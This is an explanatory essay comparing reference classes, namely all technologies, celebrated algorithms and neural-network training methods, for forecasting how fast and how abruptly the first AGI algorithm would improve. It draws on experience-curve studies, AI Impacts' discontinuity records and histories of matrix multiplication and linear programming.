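# Reference classes for predicting how the first AGI algorithm would improve

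## The question and the three reference classes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical computer program that could do nearly any cognitive task a person can do. Definitions vary, and the stricter ones limit how much it can cost to run. For example, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) defines AGI as AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks for no more than a human would cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider this a much higher bar than superhuman AI that is expensive to run.

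An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into a result, such as the method of long division. Most tasks allow many algorithms, and some reach the same answer in far fewer steps than others. The "first AGI algorithm" is the first program of any kind that has general intelligence, before anyone has improved it. It might need a building full of computers for a month to do what an office worker does in a morning, and then it would matter little until somebody made it cheaper. Or it could start at about the cost of a human worker and become much cheaper within weeks. Much of the thinking about the risks of AI depends on which of these people expect, because fast improvement may not leave the time to notice mistakes that slow improvement would.

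Nobody can measure the improvement of a hypothetical program, so forecasters look at how similar things improved. A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one, and a base rate is how often some feature occurs in that set. Suppose a family wants to know whether their new kitchen will be ready on time. If eight of the last ten kitchens on their street ran late, the base rate of delay is 80%. But they could also have counted every building project in the country, which would give them thousands of cases, most of them quite unlike a kitchen. Or they could have counted only the three kitchens their own builder has fitted, which are close matches but provide almost no data. Counting cases does not settle which class to use, and this problem is worse for AGI.

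Writers on AI use the word takeoff for the period in which AI goes from limited usefulness to abilities at or beyond the human level. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts an earlier debate, held on a blog in 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected a sharp change somewhere near the human level.

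### What Christiano and AI Impacts claimed in 2018

Two texts against a sudden takeoff came out within a day of each other in February 2018. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of an invention is easier to make than the invention itself, so somebody usually makes it first, and that a slightly worse AGI would change the world almost as much as AGI itself. If both claims hold, powerful near-AGI systems will already be widespread when the first AGI appears, and its arrival will be one step among many. Christiano thought this pattern had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

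The opposing argument he rated highest was that humans do science and chimpanzees do not, even though the biological differences between them are modest. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific progress, whereas engineers would tune every early AI system for usefulness, so AI comparable to a chimpanzee would already be very valuable.

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy completes a doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's normal rate. He also pointed out that AI has large effects sooner in a slow takeoff, because weaker systems transform things before AGI exists. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about a third.

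The other text, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, came from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run consequences of AI. It defined a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend, and it expressed the size of the jump in years of earlier progress. In computer chess, for instance, the group found a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years at the previous rate. The group argued that large jumps are rare across technologies in general, so the base rate is very low. It then reviewed reasons to think AGI might be special and found none of them convincing, though it called the question open.

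One item on that list bears directly on algorithms. Intelligence may be a single simple algorithm that somebody will find in one step, and because intelligence is valuable, finding it would bring a huge gain at once. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things before, yet jumps have stayed rare. It would change its mind if there were strong reasons to think intelligence an unusually simple invention and if very simple inventions also turned out to tend to cause jumps. Checking the second condition would require a different reference class, with its own base rate. Grace (2018), announcing the collection in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, wrote that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the matter still gave a sudden, local takeoff substantial probability.

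Both texts deal mostly with the period before AGI. Christiano said the disagreement was mostly about what happens before powerful AGI exists. How the first AGI algorithm improves after that is a separate question, but the answer depends partly on what came before. If a long series of slightly worse versions comes first, people will have spent years tinkering with close relatives of the algorithm and will already have found some of the easy improvements. All of those improvements would still be available if the algorithm arrived without close predecessors.

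### The proposal of three classes

Fourteen months later, someone asked on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, whether any established researcher had written a proper rebuttal of the two texts. Nobody could point to one, but some people attempted rebuttals in the thread. Gloor wrote a long answer, in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* (2019). A participant who had presented Christiano's essay to a reading group and made a video called "If AGI was Matrix Multiplication" wrote a shorter one. The choice between three reference classes comes from the exchange that followed this shorter answer.

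Christiano's essay had asked for a clear historical case of a key insight that turned an unsolvable problem into a solvable one, and the video offers matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two large ones by the textbook rule takes an enormous number of small multiplications and additions. In the video, a series of four key insights cuts the time for such a calculation from a decade to a year, then to a day, then to a second. The example was presented as neither canonical nor quite what Christiano had asked for, and the insights as moderate rather than especially brilliant. The claim was that moderate improvements of this kind, if the first AGI algorithm went through them, would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI. Whether they would be enough depends on how advances in AI affect further AI research,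 which can't be learned from the history of matrix multiplication.

Christiano objected that the fast methods had made little difference to the matrices people multiply in practice. He agreed that difficult theory and clever insights are sometimes critical, but said one should remember how exceptional such cases are. The video's maker answered that at least one of the steps, splitting the work across many machines, is in practical use. That step saves time without reducing the number of arithmetic operations, so it is an odd example of algorithmic improvement. The more interesting part of the answer concerned the word "exceptional", because how exceptional a case is depends on what one compares it with.

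One possible reference class is improvement on all problems that people have worked on. The answer conceded that most improvement in this class looks slow and continuous, and comes more from experience than from insight. AI Impacts started from a similar class, and Christiano's remark about exceptional cases also applies to it.

A much narrower reference class includes only improvements to algorithms, but it is still rich in examples. A book on the history of algorithms contains many gains that came from difficult theory and clever ideas, and matrix multiplication does not stand out among them. Presumably, most of these trajectories would be enough for an intelligence explosion if the first AGI algorithm followed them. According to the answer, however, a history book gives a highly biased view because it tends to pick out the most impressive trajectories. The video's maker did not know how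 to overcome this selection bias.

An even narrower class is the improvement of AI algorithms. The example in the answer was the training of artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, which learn a task from examples by adjusting many internal values. That trajectory "would surely be explosive". But the maker of the video had an intuition that this class was too narrow, since the first AGI algorithm could differ substantially from earlier AI algorithms.

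The record of language models may be a poor guide to the first AGI algorithm if that algorithm works more like a brain. The comments under *Foom and doom 1*, an essay that contrasts AGI resembling the human brain with today's language models, focused on imitation. Brains rely on copying much less than language models, which owe much of their ability to copying human text. One commenter thought the difference smaller than it looks, because engineers could also add a great deal of imitation to a brain-like algorithm, which would make it useful earlier and smooth out the takeoff.

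The proposal has weaknesses beyond those its author admitted. It gives only general impressions of each class, with no measurements, so "surely" seems too strong. The classes also nest, since methods for training neural networks are algorithms and algorithms are among the things people have worked on. Progress can therefore have been fast in the narrowest class and slow in the widest, so a forecaster has to ask what makes the fast cases different and whether AGI shares it.

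### Speed, lumpiness and source

The widest class is described as slow, continuous progress from experience. These properties need not go together, and fast progress need not be sudden or come from insight, so it is useful to ask separately how fast the algorithm improves, how lumpy its progress is, and where that progress comes from. The reading group that discussed Christiano's essay made a similar complaint about his definition of fast takeoff, which in its view combined speed in clock time, smoothness around the human level, and whether one project gets far ahead of all the others. The last of these concerns competition between developers more than the improvement of an algorithm.

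The speed and lumpiness of improvement can be calculated separately. Suppose a method improves in several steps, which make it faster by factors of f₁, f₂ and so on. The total gain, counted in doublings, is log₂ f₁ + log₂ f₂ + … . The speed of improvement is that total divided by the time it took. Lumpiness is the degree to which the total comes from a few large steps, and one simple measure of it is the largest step's share of the total.

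In the video's figures, going from a decade to a year is a factor of 10, from a year to a day a factor of 365, and from a day to a second a factor of 86,400. These are about 3.3, 8.5 and 16.4 doublings of speed, or 28.2 in all. The last step supplies 58% of the total, so the path is very lumpy. It would be equally lumpy whether the three steps took fifty years, averaging one doubling every 21 months or so, or a single year, averaging one every 13 days.

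Progress can also be fast without lumps. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep but has no sudden jumps in height. Davidson forecasts this kind of progress, with about three years between AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, then significantly superhuman AI within another year. Gloor argued that continuous progress could still look discontinuous. If ability climbs steeply enough near the human level, and developers release a new system only every two months, each system may be far ahead of the last even though the underlying curve has no break. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* also distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from a fast, continuous one, and argues that the shift in arguments about AI safety lowered confidence only in the discontinuous kind.

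AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, so the same gain counts for less in a field that was already improving quickly. A tenfold gain is worth 3.3 years of progress where performance doubles every year, and 78 years where it grows by 3% a year. A field may therefore have few discontinuities because it hardly improves or because it improves so fast that large gains look ordinary.

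Progress can come from insight, meaning a new idea that one can state and check without long practice, or from experience, meaning the gains from repeated use, production, trial and tinkering. Most real improvements mix the two. For the three reference classes, the relevant trajectory of the first AGI algorithm is its improvement from version to version, rather than the learning curve of a single system. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess by playing against itself, showed no great jump in its own learning curve. But its designers had rebuilt the architecture of its predecessor, AlphaGo, and the new design learned along a much steeper curve. Some who expect a fast takeoff think the main disagreement is whether early AGI will improve mostly because existing systems move up their curves or because new systems start on steeper ones.

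A commute shows how freely the three properties combine. Suppose someone starts a job 50 minutes from home. Over three weeks, they try different departure times and places to stand on the platform, and shorten the trip a minute at a time to 35 minutes. Their progress is fast, smooth and based on experience. A neighbour makes the same journey in 50 minutes for ten years, until a colleague mentions a footbridge behind the station. The next morning the trip takes 30 minutes. The neighbour's progress came in one lump from a simple insight, but it was slow over the decade. If the neighbour had found the footbridge by taking a wrong turn, the lump would have been just as large but would have come from trial and error.

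The three-class proposal covers speed, smoothness and source only for the widest class. For algorithms, it refers to clever insights and to trajectories that would suffice for an explosion. The claim about trajectories concerns the size of the gain at least as much as its pace, since a method can become a million times faster over a century. For neural networks, the proposal describes improvement only as "explosive".

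| Reference class | Speed | Lumpiness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems people have worked on | Slow | Low; mostly continuous | More experience than insight |
| Algorithms | Presumably enough for an intelligence explosion in most cases; no rate given | Not stated; high if a few insights carry most of the gain | Many gains from difficult theory and clever insights |
| Methods for training neural networks | "Surely" explosive; no rate given | Not stated | Not stated |

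## Records of progress across many technologies

Nobody has compiled a record of progress on all the problems people have worked on. Many problems have no agreed measure of success, and people who give up on one rarely leave yearly records of their results. Forecasters instead rely on yearly prices and output for a few dozen products, and on series of records such as the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing or the height of the tallest building. Price series are better for judging how fast and how predictably technologies improve, and record series for judging how often they improve suddenly.

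### Experience curves

The best-known regularity in price series goes back to 1936, when Theodore Wright described how airplanes became cheaper to build as factories built more of them. He put this down to workers' growing experience and better tools. His relation, now called the experience curve or Wright's law, is

cost = a·x^(−b)

where x is cumulative output (all the units ever made), a is the cost of the first unit and b is a constant that differs between products. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so every doubling cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−b). Going from one million units to two million helps as much as going from one thousand to two thousand, though it takes a thousand times as many extra units.

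*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated b at 0.38 for solar panels. Since 2^(−0.38) is about 0.77, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the price by about 23%. Cumulative output doubled roughly every 2.2 years, so the price would fall by about 11% a year. At that rate, a panel that starts at $100 would cost about $7 after ten doublings, which would take 22 years.

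A large b does not guarantee fast progress, because the rate of progress also depends on how quickly output grows. In the same data, a doubling of output cut the price of isopropyl alcohol by 69% and the price of beer by only 15%. But at the growth rates in the data, output of isopropyl alcohol would take 30 years to double, while output of beer would take less than five years. The two prices therefore fell at almost the same rate, a little under 4% a year.

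Prices fell at very different rates across the 51 products in this dataset. The price of hard disk drives fell by about 45% a year, which halves it in 14 months, while the price of sodium fell by 1.3% a year and would take half a century to halve. The estimates imply a median fall of roughly 6 or 7% a year, which halves the price in about ten years. It is therefore fair to call the typical decline slow, but the rates vary too widely for a confident forecast about any new product.

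### Tests of forecasting rules

If these trends continue reliably, a forecaster who knew only the earlier prices should have been able to predict the later ones. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested this for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For every possible starting year, the researchers fitted a rule to the prices before it, forecast the later prices and compared the forecasts with what happened. This method, called hindcasting, protects against rules that describe the past well but predict badly.

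They compared six rules. One was a general version of Moore's law, which was originally an observation about the number of transistors on a computer chip. In the general version, cost falls by a constant percentage every year, however much anyone produces.

| Cost depends on | Performance in the hindcasts |
|---|---|
| Cumulative output (Wright's law) | Best overall |
| Cumulative output up to the previous year | Similar to Wright's law |
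| Calendar time (Moore's law) | Close behind, slightly worse over long periods |
| Output in the current year only | Worse over short periods |
| Current output and earlier cumulative output | Worse over long periods |
| Time and cumulative output together | Fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it |

The five remaining rules differed little in accuracy. If the errors are read as base-10 logarithms, as in the paper's own illustration, a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. Errors varied roughly ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Some of the best forecasts were for beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium. Beer, sodium and aluminium also improved slowly, which made their prices easier to predict.

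Nagy and colleagues found that many ordinary products improve exponentially, though more slowly than computers, contrary to Bill Gates's remark that exponential improvement is rare and that computers have spoiled people into expecting it. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modeled Moore's law as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost falls by a fixed amount each year on average, with random shocks that have permanent effects. They applied the model to 53 technologies and found that it estimated the size of forecast errors well.

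Lafond and colleagues extended the method to experience curves, using 51 of those technologies. They fitted each forecast to only six years of data and looked up to twenty years ahead. When output grows steadily, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

where σ² measures the yearly shocks and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, here five. The first term is the accumulation of future shocks, and the second comes from misjudging the trend itself. At five years the terms are equal. At twenty years they are 20 and 80, so four fifths of the expected squared error comes from having estimated the trend on too little data. Anyone who extrapolates the first few years of a new technology, or of a new algorithm, has the same problem.

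Wright's law again did only slightly better than Moore's, even though the team gave it the true future output, which a real forecaster would have to guess. When one rule's price forecast was too high, the other's usually was too.

These tests support smooth progress over decades more than from year to year. Solar prices fell by an average of 12% a year (in logarithms), but the yearly changes had a standard deviation of 15%. If the changes follow a bell curve, prices will rise in about one year out of five.

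### Why the records do not identify the source of progress

Moore's law, which has no role for experience, fits prices almost as well as Wright's law, so the success of Wright's law in forecasting prices doesn't by itself show that people get better at making things by making them. Both laws hold if cumulative output grows exponentially, as e^(gt), and cost falls exponentially, as e^(−mt). Cost is then proportional to cumulative output raised to the power −m/g, whatever made it fall, which is Wright's law with b = m/g. For solar panels, m is 0.121 and g is 0.318, so b should be 0.38, the same as the value estimated directly from prices and output.

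Devendra Sahal made this point in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues confirmed it in their data, where cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. To separate the two laws, they would have needed enough products whose output grew differently. Even strong swings in yearly production help less than one might expect, because adding up output over all the years smooths them out.

Causation could also run in the opposite direction, since people buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper. Or research could lower the cost while production grows for other reasons. Lafond and colleagues discuss several possibilities, including the argument, from a study of a chemical producer, that experience matters because it leads a firm to expect higher sales and so spend more on research. They conclude that the correlation between cost and cumulative output is well established but the causal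 relationship is not.

The term "experience curve" can also mislead because it is applied to more than Wright studied. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright looked only at better manufacturing of a fixed design. The later price series span many design changes. A transistor in a modern chip has little in common with a standalone transistor from the 1950s, and much of the fall in its price must be due to new ideas about how to make and arrange transistors. A forecaster who attributes the whole fall to experience is assuming that experience also produced those ideas.

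Steady progress can also depend on a growing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compares the pace of improvement with the number of researchers behind it. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. With a constant number of researchers, progress would presumably have slowed long ago. A smooth trend is therefore not evidence that improvements remain equally easy to find, and a forecaster who extends one to the first AGI algorithm is also making an assumption about how much research it will receive.

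### How often technologies jump

Price series for whole industries obscure sudden jumps, because an average over many factories changes gradually even when one of them makes a breakthrough. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked at series of records instead.

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped. They came from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, conversations, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. About fifty had not been fully investigated by the end of 2019. AI Impacts (2019) said that it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and that the sample was heavily skewed towards large jumps because it had been looking for them.

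The researchers again measured each jump in years of earlier progress, minus the time elapsed. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in that time, so the jump is 95 years. This rule does not count it as a jump when a field stagnates for a century and then catches up with its old trend all at once.

Of the 38 trends investigated, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years and 15 had one of more than a hundred. Some trends were so noisy or sparse that a point far from the line was not very surprising, so the researchers also judged whether each jump was a clear departure from the trend. Twelve trends (32%) had a clear jump of more than a hundred years, and ten events accounted for these jumps.

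| Event | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
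| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

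The list leaves out some famous inventions. Penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis, partly because earlier treatments already worked fairly well. Whitney's cotton gin probably caused a moderate jump in the cotton one person could clean in a day, but the data are poor. Neither of the two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, jumped by as much as ten years of progress, although the neural network AlexNet made a celebrated advance in image recognition in 2012.

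Most progress came in smaller steps, even though the sample favoured large jumps. As a rough measure of lumpiness, clear jumps of over a hundred years supplied an average of 14% of a trend's total progress, and 38% in the trends that had at least one.

A record can jump without a brilliant insight if gradual progress crosses a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the transatlantic flight this way. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed did not count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the necessary distance of about 1,600 miles. Sixteen years of gradual gains in speed then entered the record on a single day. Similarly, an unpowered object can only cross an ocean if it is moving extremely fast, so the first missile to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Someone who watched rocket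 speeds before 1957 could have predicted that jump.

Other jumps had more to do with money and ambition. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship of that size was a good idea. It lost money for years. The size of its jump also depends on how the earlier trend is modelled. If ship sizes were already growing hyperbolically, as they appear to have been in the naval data, the jump shrinks from 400 years of progress to between 11 and 13. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor seem to owe more to insight, since both followed from surprising discoveries in physics, but the bomb also took an enormous research programme. Grace lists whether jumps come more from insights than from steady effort among the questions the project had not answered.

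Jumps were most common in measures of product features, such as the size of a ship, which are good to have but aren't the main purpose of the product. The investigation put 16 measures in this class, and they had 4.6 jumps each on average, against 0.7 for the other 22. AI Impacts had earlier suggested that this might happen because people will spend heavily to cross a threshold early if crossing it would make a product far more valuable, which makes the improvement expensive. Nuclear weapons fit this explanation, because they raised the energy per kilogram of explosive thousands of times over without clearly making explosions cheaper.

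For the first AGI algorithm, the rate of progress after a jump may matter more than the jump itself. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden arrival of AGI would be a reason to expect fast improvement afterwards, and the rarity of jumps would be weaker evidence against fast progress than against abrupt progress.

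### From past jumps to a base rate for AGI

When AI Impacts argued in 2018 that the low base rate of jumps in other technologies should apply to AGI, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. The 2020 count supports the argument less. Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. The 32% share is at best an upper bound for technologies in general, because of how AI Impacts chose its cases.

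A less selective sample gives a lower figure. The post *a prior for technological discontinuities* examines 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably did not have jumps in mind. After reading briefly about each technology, its author judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps (24% of the sample) seemed big. The author guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 out of 50, or 8%. AI Impacts' own investigation gives this guess a little support. It covered eight of the technologies, and three of the seven that the author rated as plausibly big jumps had passed. These quick judgments by one person suggest a base rate of perhaps one technology in ten. For AI, the author raised the figure to about 30% based on general forecasting experience, but admitted having no principled method for the adjustment.

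The base rate also depends on whether one counts years or progress. Clear jumps equal to more than a century of progress occurred in about 0.1% of the years in an average trend, but supplied 14% of the progress. The yearly rate is the natural one to use for an ordinary decade, and it makes a jump look very unlikely. The share of progress is a better guide if the first AGI algorithm goes through a century's worth of improvement in two years. The yearly rate would then give a chance of about 0.2% simply because the period is short, even though there is as much room for large steps as in a normal century.

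Two of the objections that AI Impacts considered are reasons to think AGI is unlike most technologies. One is that intelligence may be a single simple algorithm. Supporters of this idea point out that evolution found intelligence fairly quickly, and that the mental steps needed to play Go may be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. Some suspect that today's deep learning is already the algorithm. If so, the insight has already happened and the algorithm only has to be run on enough hardware, which would normally give gradual progress. The group's reply relied on jumps in progress being rare, so it was stronger when the group knew of only five.

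The other objection is that a new technology can start at a high level. The method excludes the step from nothing to something, because otherwise the first roller coaster would count as an infinite jump in the number of roller coasters. But first versions sometimes start high on other measures too. The first airplane was about 40 feet wide, and its builders didn't have to work up to that from a tiny one. AGI would be the first entry in an unusually new category, so it might start high on something important. AI Impacts answered that if a measure is important, people will already have been making progress on it by other means. Nobody cared about the width of flying machines, but people had long cared about turning resources into profit, and an AGI that started high on that measure would appear as a jump in the existing trend. Since such jumps are rare, the group thought starting high was unlikely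 to matter.

Several events in the 2020 list are of this kind. The telegraph, the airplane and the missile each outperformed long-dominant ships or airplanes by a huge margin at the first attempt. But the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. A ship was still faster for a text of more than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after roughly a month. An AGI algorithm could likewise start far ahead on one measure but be too slow or expensive for most work. Its economic effect would then depend mostly on later improvements.

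### What the records leave out

The price data include only products for which someone kept records. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and output, measured in a consistent unit. Lafond and colleagues started from technologies that had shown significant improvement, took most of their data from published experience curves and kept only products with growing output. They warn of a strong sample bias. The data omit failed products and problems on which nobody made progress, so the typical problem has probably improved more slowly than the typical product in these data. Selection can similarly distort histories of algorithms.

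The studies also pool technologies that have little in common. Nagy and colleagues assumed that every technology follows the same general process with its own parameters, which worked well enough for comparing forecasting rules. But someone predicting a new technology mainly wants to know its parameters. The yearly rate of improvement differs by a factor of about 45 between sodium and hard disks, so knowing that AGI is a technology does little to narrow down how fast it would improve.

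It is also unclear how an experience curve would apply to an algorithm. Wright's workers learned by building more airplanes, but a programmer learns nothing by making more copies of a finished program. Cumulative output could instead mean the number of times people run the program, the number of versions they try or the hours they spend on research, and each measure would give a different curve. The price records don't show which measure to use, because almost everything in them came from a factory, a mine or a power plant.

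## Histories of celebrated algorithms, checked against competitions

Books on algorithms give a very different impression of progress than price records do. Their best chapters describe how someone found that a calculation everyone thought necessary could be skipped, which cut a job from hours to seconds. Matrix multiplication, the example in the video about AGI, is a good test of this impression because mathematicians can count exactly how many operations each method needs.

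### Matrix multiplication

The textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices computes each entry of the result from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second, which takes n multiplications. The result has n² entries, so the method takes n³ multiplications in total and nearly as many additions. Doubling n makes the computation take about eight times as long.

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do better. Cut each matrix into four square blocks, and call them a, b, c, d in the first matrix and e, f, g, h in the second, reading left to right and top to bottom. By the textbook rule, the four blocks of the result are

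ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg, cf + dh

which takes eight multiplications of blocks. Strassen's method needs only seven:

p₁ = (a + d)(e + h), p₂ = (c + d)e, p₃ = a(f − h), p₄ = d(g − e),

p₅ = (a + b)h, p₆ = (c − a)(e + f), p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The four blocks of the result are then

p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇, p₃ + p₅, p₂ + p₄, p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆

The second of these is easy to check: p₃ + p₅ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh. The method saves one multiplication in eight but uses 18 additions and subtractions of blocks, where the textbook rule uses four. This reduces the total work for large blocks, since adding two of them takes far less work than multiplying them.

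The large gain comes from applying the trick repeatedly, since each of the seven products multiplies two smaller matrices and can be broken down the same way. Every halving of the block size multiplies the number of products by seven instead of eight, so the total work grows as n raised to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Ignoring constant factors, the textbook rule takes 10¹² multiplications for n = 10,000, and Strassen's takes about 1.7 × 10¹¹, or about a sixth as many.

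In practice, constant factors make the saving smaller than 6. That figure assumes that the program keeps halving until the blocks are single numbers, but for small blocks the extra additions take longer than the multiplication they save, so practical programs stop early. A program that stops after four halvings, with blocks of 625 × 625, saves a factor of (8/7)⁴, or about 1.7.

By 1990, other mathematicians had lowered the exponent to 2.376, with a method by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd, and a 2024 paper by Josh Alman and colleagues lowered it to about 2.3713. It can't fall below 2, because writing down the result takes n² steps. Of the total fall from 3, 31% came from Strassen, 69% from the next two decades, and less than 1% from the 34 years after 1990. At n = 10,000, the improvements since 1990 would save about 4% of the work even in theory.

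Nobody uses these later methods for real calculations. An exponent describes how fast the work grows with n but leaves out the constant factor. The later methods have such large constant factors that they would be faster than simpler methods only on matrices too big for any computer. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer's essay on speedups encountered in ordinary work, calls such methods useless in practice. So Christiano's objection to the video, that fast multiplication has made little difference to the matrices people actually multiply, is right about nearly every method after Strassen's.

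People have also made ordinary matrix multiplication much faster in less famous ways. The essay compares two programs that multiply 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. A simple one in Python took over two minutes, and a standard library took about 0.04 seconds, which is more than 3,000 times faster. The programmer attributes most of the speedup to a faster language and better use of the small, fast memory next to the processor, and perhaps a little to Strassen. Strassen's idea could save at most a factor of about 4 at that size, even ignoring constants. A history of matrix multiplication that follows the exponent therefore covers the insights but leaves out the careful engineering that produced most of the gain in this comparison.

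### Grötschel's production-planning model

Linear programming, unlike the exponent of matrix multiplication, concerns a calculation that a company might need. It finds the best values for a set of quantities when the only limits are on sums of those quantities with fixed weights. A bakery could use it to decide how much bread and cake to make from a limited supply of flour and oven time. Industrial versions can have millions of quantities.

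*Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report to the US president from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, contains a much-repeated claim by the mathematician Martin Grötschel about a production-planning model. He said the model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of about 43 million times. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

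Hardware contributed about 10 doublings in speed and algorithms about 15.4, or 61% of the total. The algorithms doubled in speed slightly more than once a year for fifteen years. An AGI algorithm that improved at this rate for five years would need about a thirtieth of the computing power it needed at the start.

The council called the model "just one example" but still concluded that in many areas better algorithms had contributed far more than faster processors. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, a survey of 113 algorithm families, points out that the support for this conclusion came from linear solvers. A single planning model is weak evidence about linear programming and even weaker evidence about algorithms in general, especially if somebody chose it because its speedup was so large.

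### How selection distorts a history

Problems get into books and reports because somebody made striking progress on them. An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose people have worked on 100 problems for thirty years, with no progress on 50, modest progress on 36 and huge progress on 14. A historian is more likely to write about a problem the more progress people have made on it.

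| Progress | Problems | Chance of being in the book | Expected entries | Share of the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 9.7% |
| Modest | 36 | 30% | 10.8 | 41.7% |
| Huge | 14 | 90% | 12.6 | 48.6% |

Even if every entry in the book is accurate, a reader will conclude that about half of all problems improve hugely, when the true figure is 14%. The book also overstates the average improvement. If modest progress means a factor of 10 and huge progress a factor of 1,000, the average problem improved by 2.6 doublings, but the average problem in the book improved by 6.2.

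Someone who knew the chance of each kind of problem being in the book could correct the bias by dividing each number of entries by its chance. The 12.6 huge improvers would become 14 again, and the 2.5 failures would become 50. But nobody knows these chances for real histories, and the result depends heavily on the smallest one. If a failed problem had a 1% chance of being in the book, the 2.5 entries in an identical book would represent 250 failures, and huge improvers would make up less than 5% of all problems.

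Selection can also favor one source of progress over another. An idea such as Strassen's fits on a page and has an author, whereas ten years of memory tuning is dull to read about, so a history will probably overrepresent insights even when it covers the right problems. The writer also has to choose which instance of a problem to time and which year to start from. The video's maker was right to call a history of algorithms a biased guide, but the bias has several sources, and adding examples from the same kind of book removes none of them.

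### Grace's six domains

A partial remedy is to use records that somebody started keeping before the results were known. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked for such records to forecast how intelligence might improve once it becomes an algorithmic problem. She wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Among other things, she asked how fast and how smoothly algorithms improve, and how much of the improvement comes from large insights rather than later tinkering. She called the result a collection of first glances, limited to areas where improvement is easy to measure.

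| Domain | Progress she reported | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (SAT) | 5–15% a year in competitions, much faster in retrospective surveys | Competitions, and problems chosen afterwards |
| Games | About 50 rating points a year in chess, one stone a year in Go | Rating lists, tournaments and experts' estimates |
| Factoring | Record numbers grew by 5.5 digits a year | Records set with ever more computing time |
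| Physics simulations | About half of all improvement came from software | Examples from a report that argued for such projects |
| Operations research | Some integer-programming solvers doubled in speed every year | Mostly tests by the makers of the software |
| Machine learning | Accuracy rose by less and less in many areas | Public evaluations and expert opinion |

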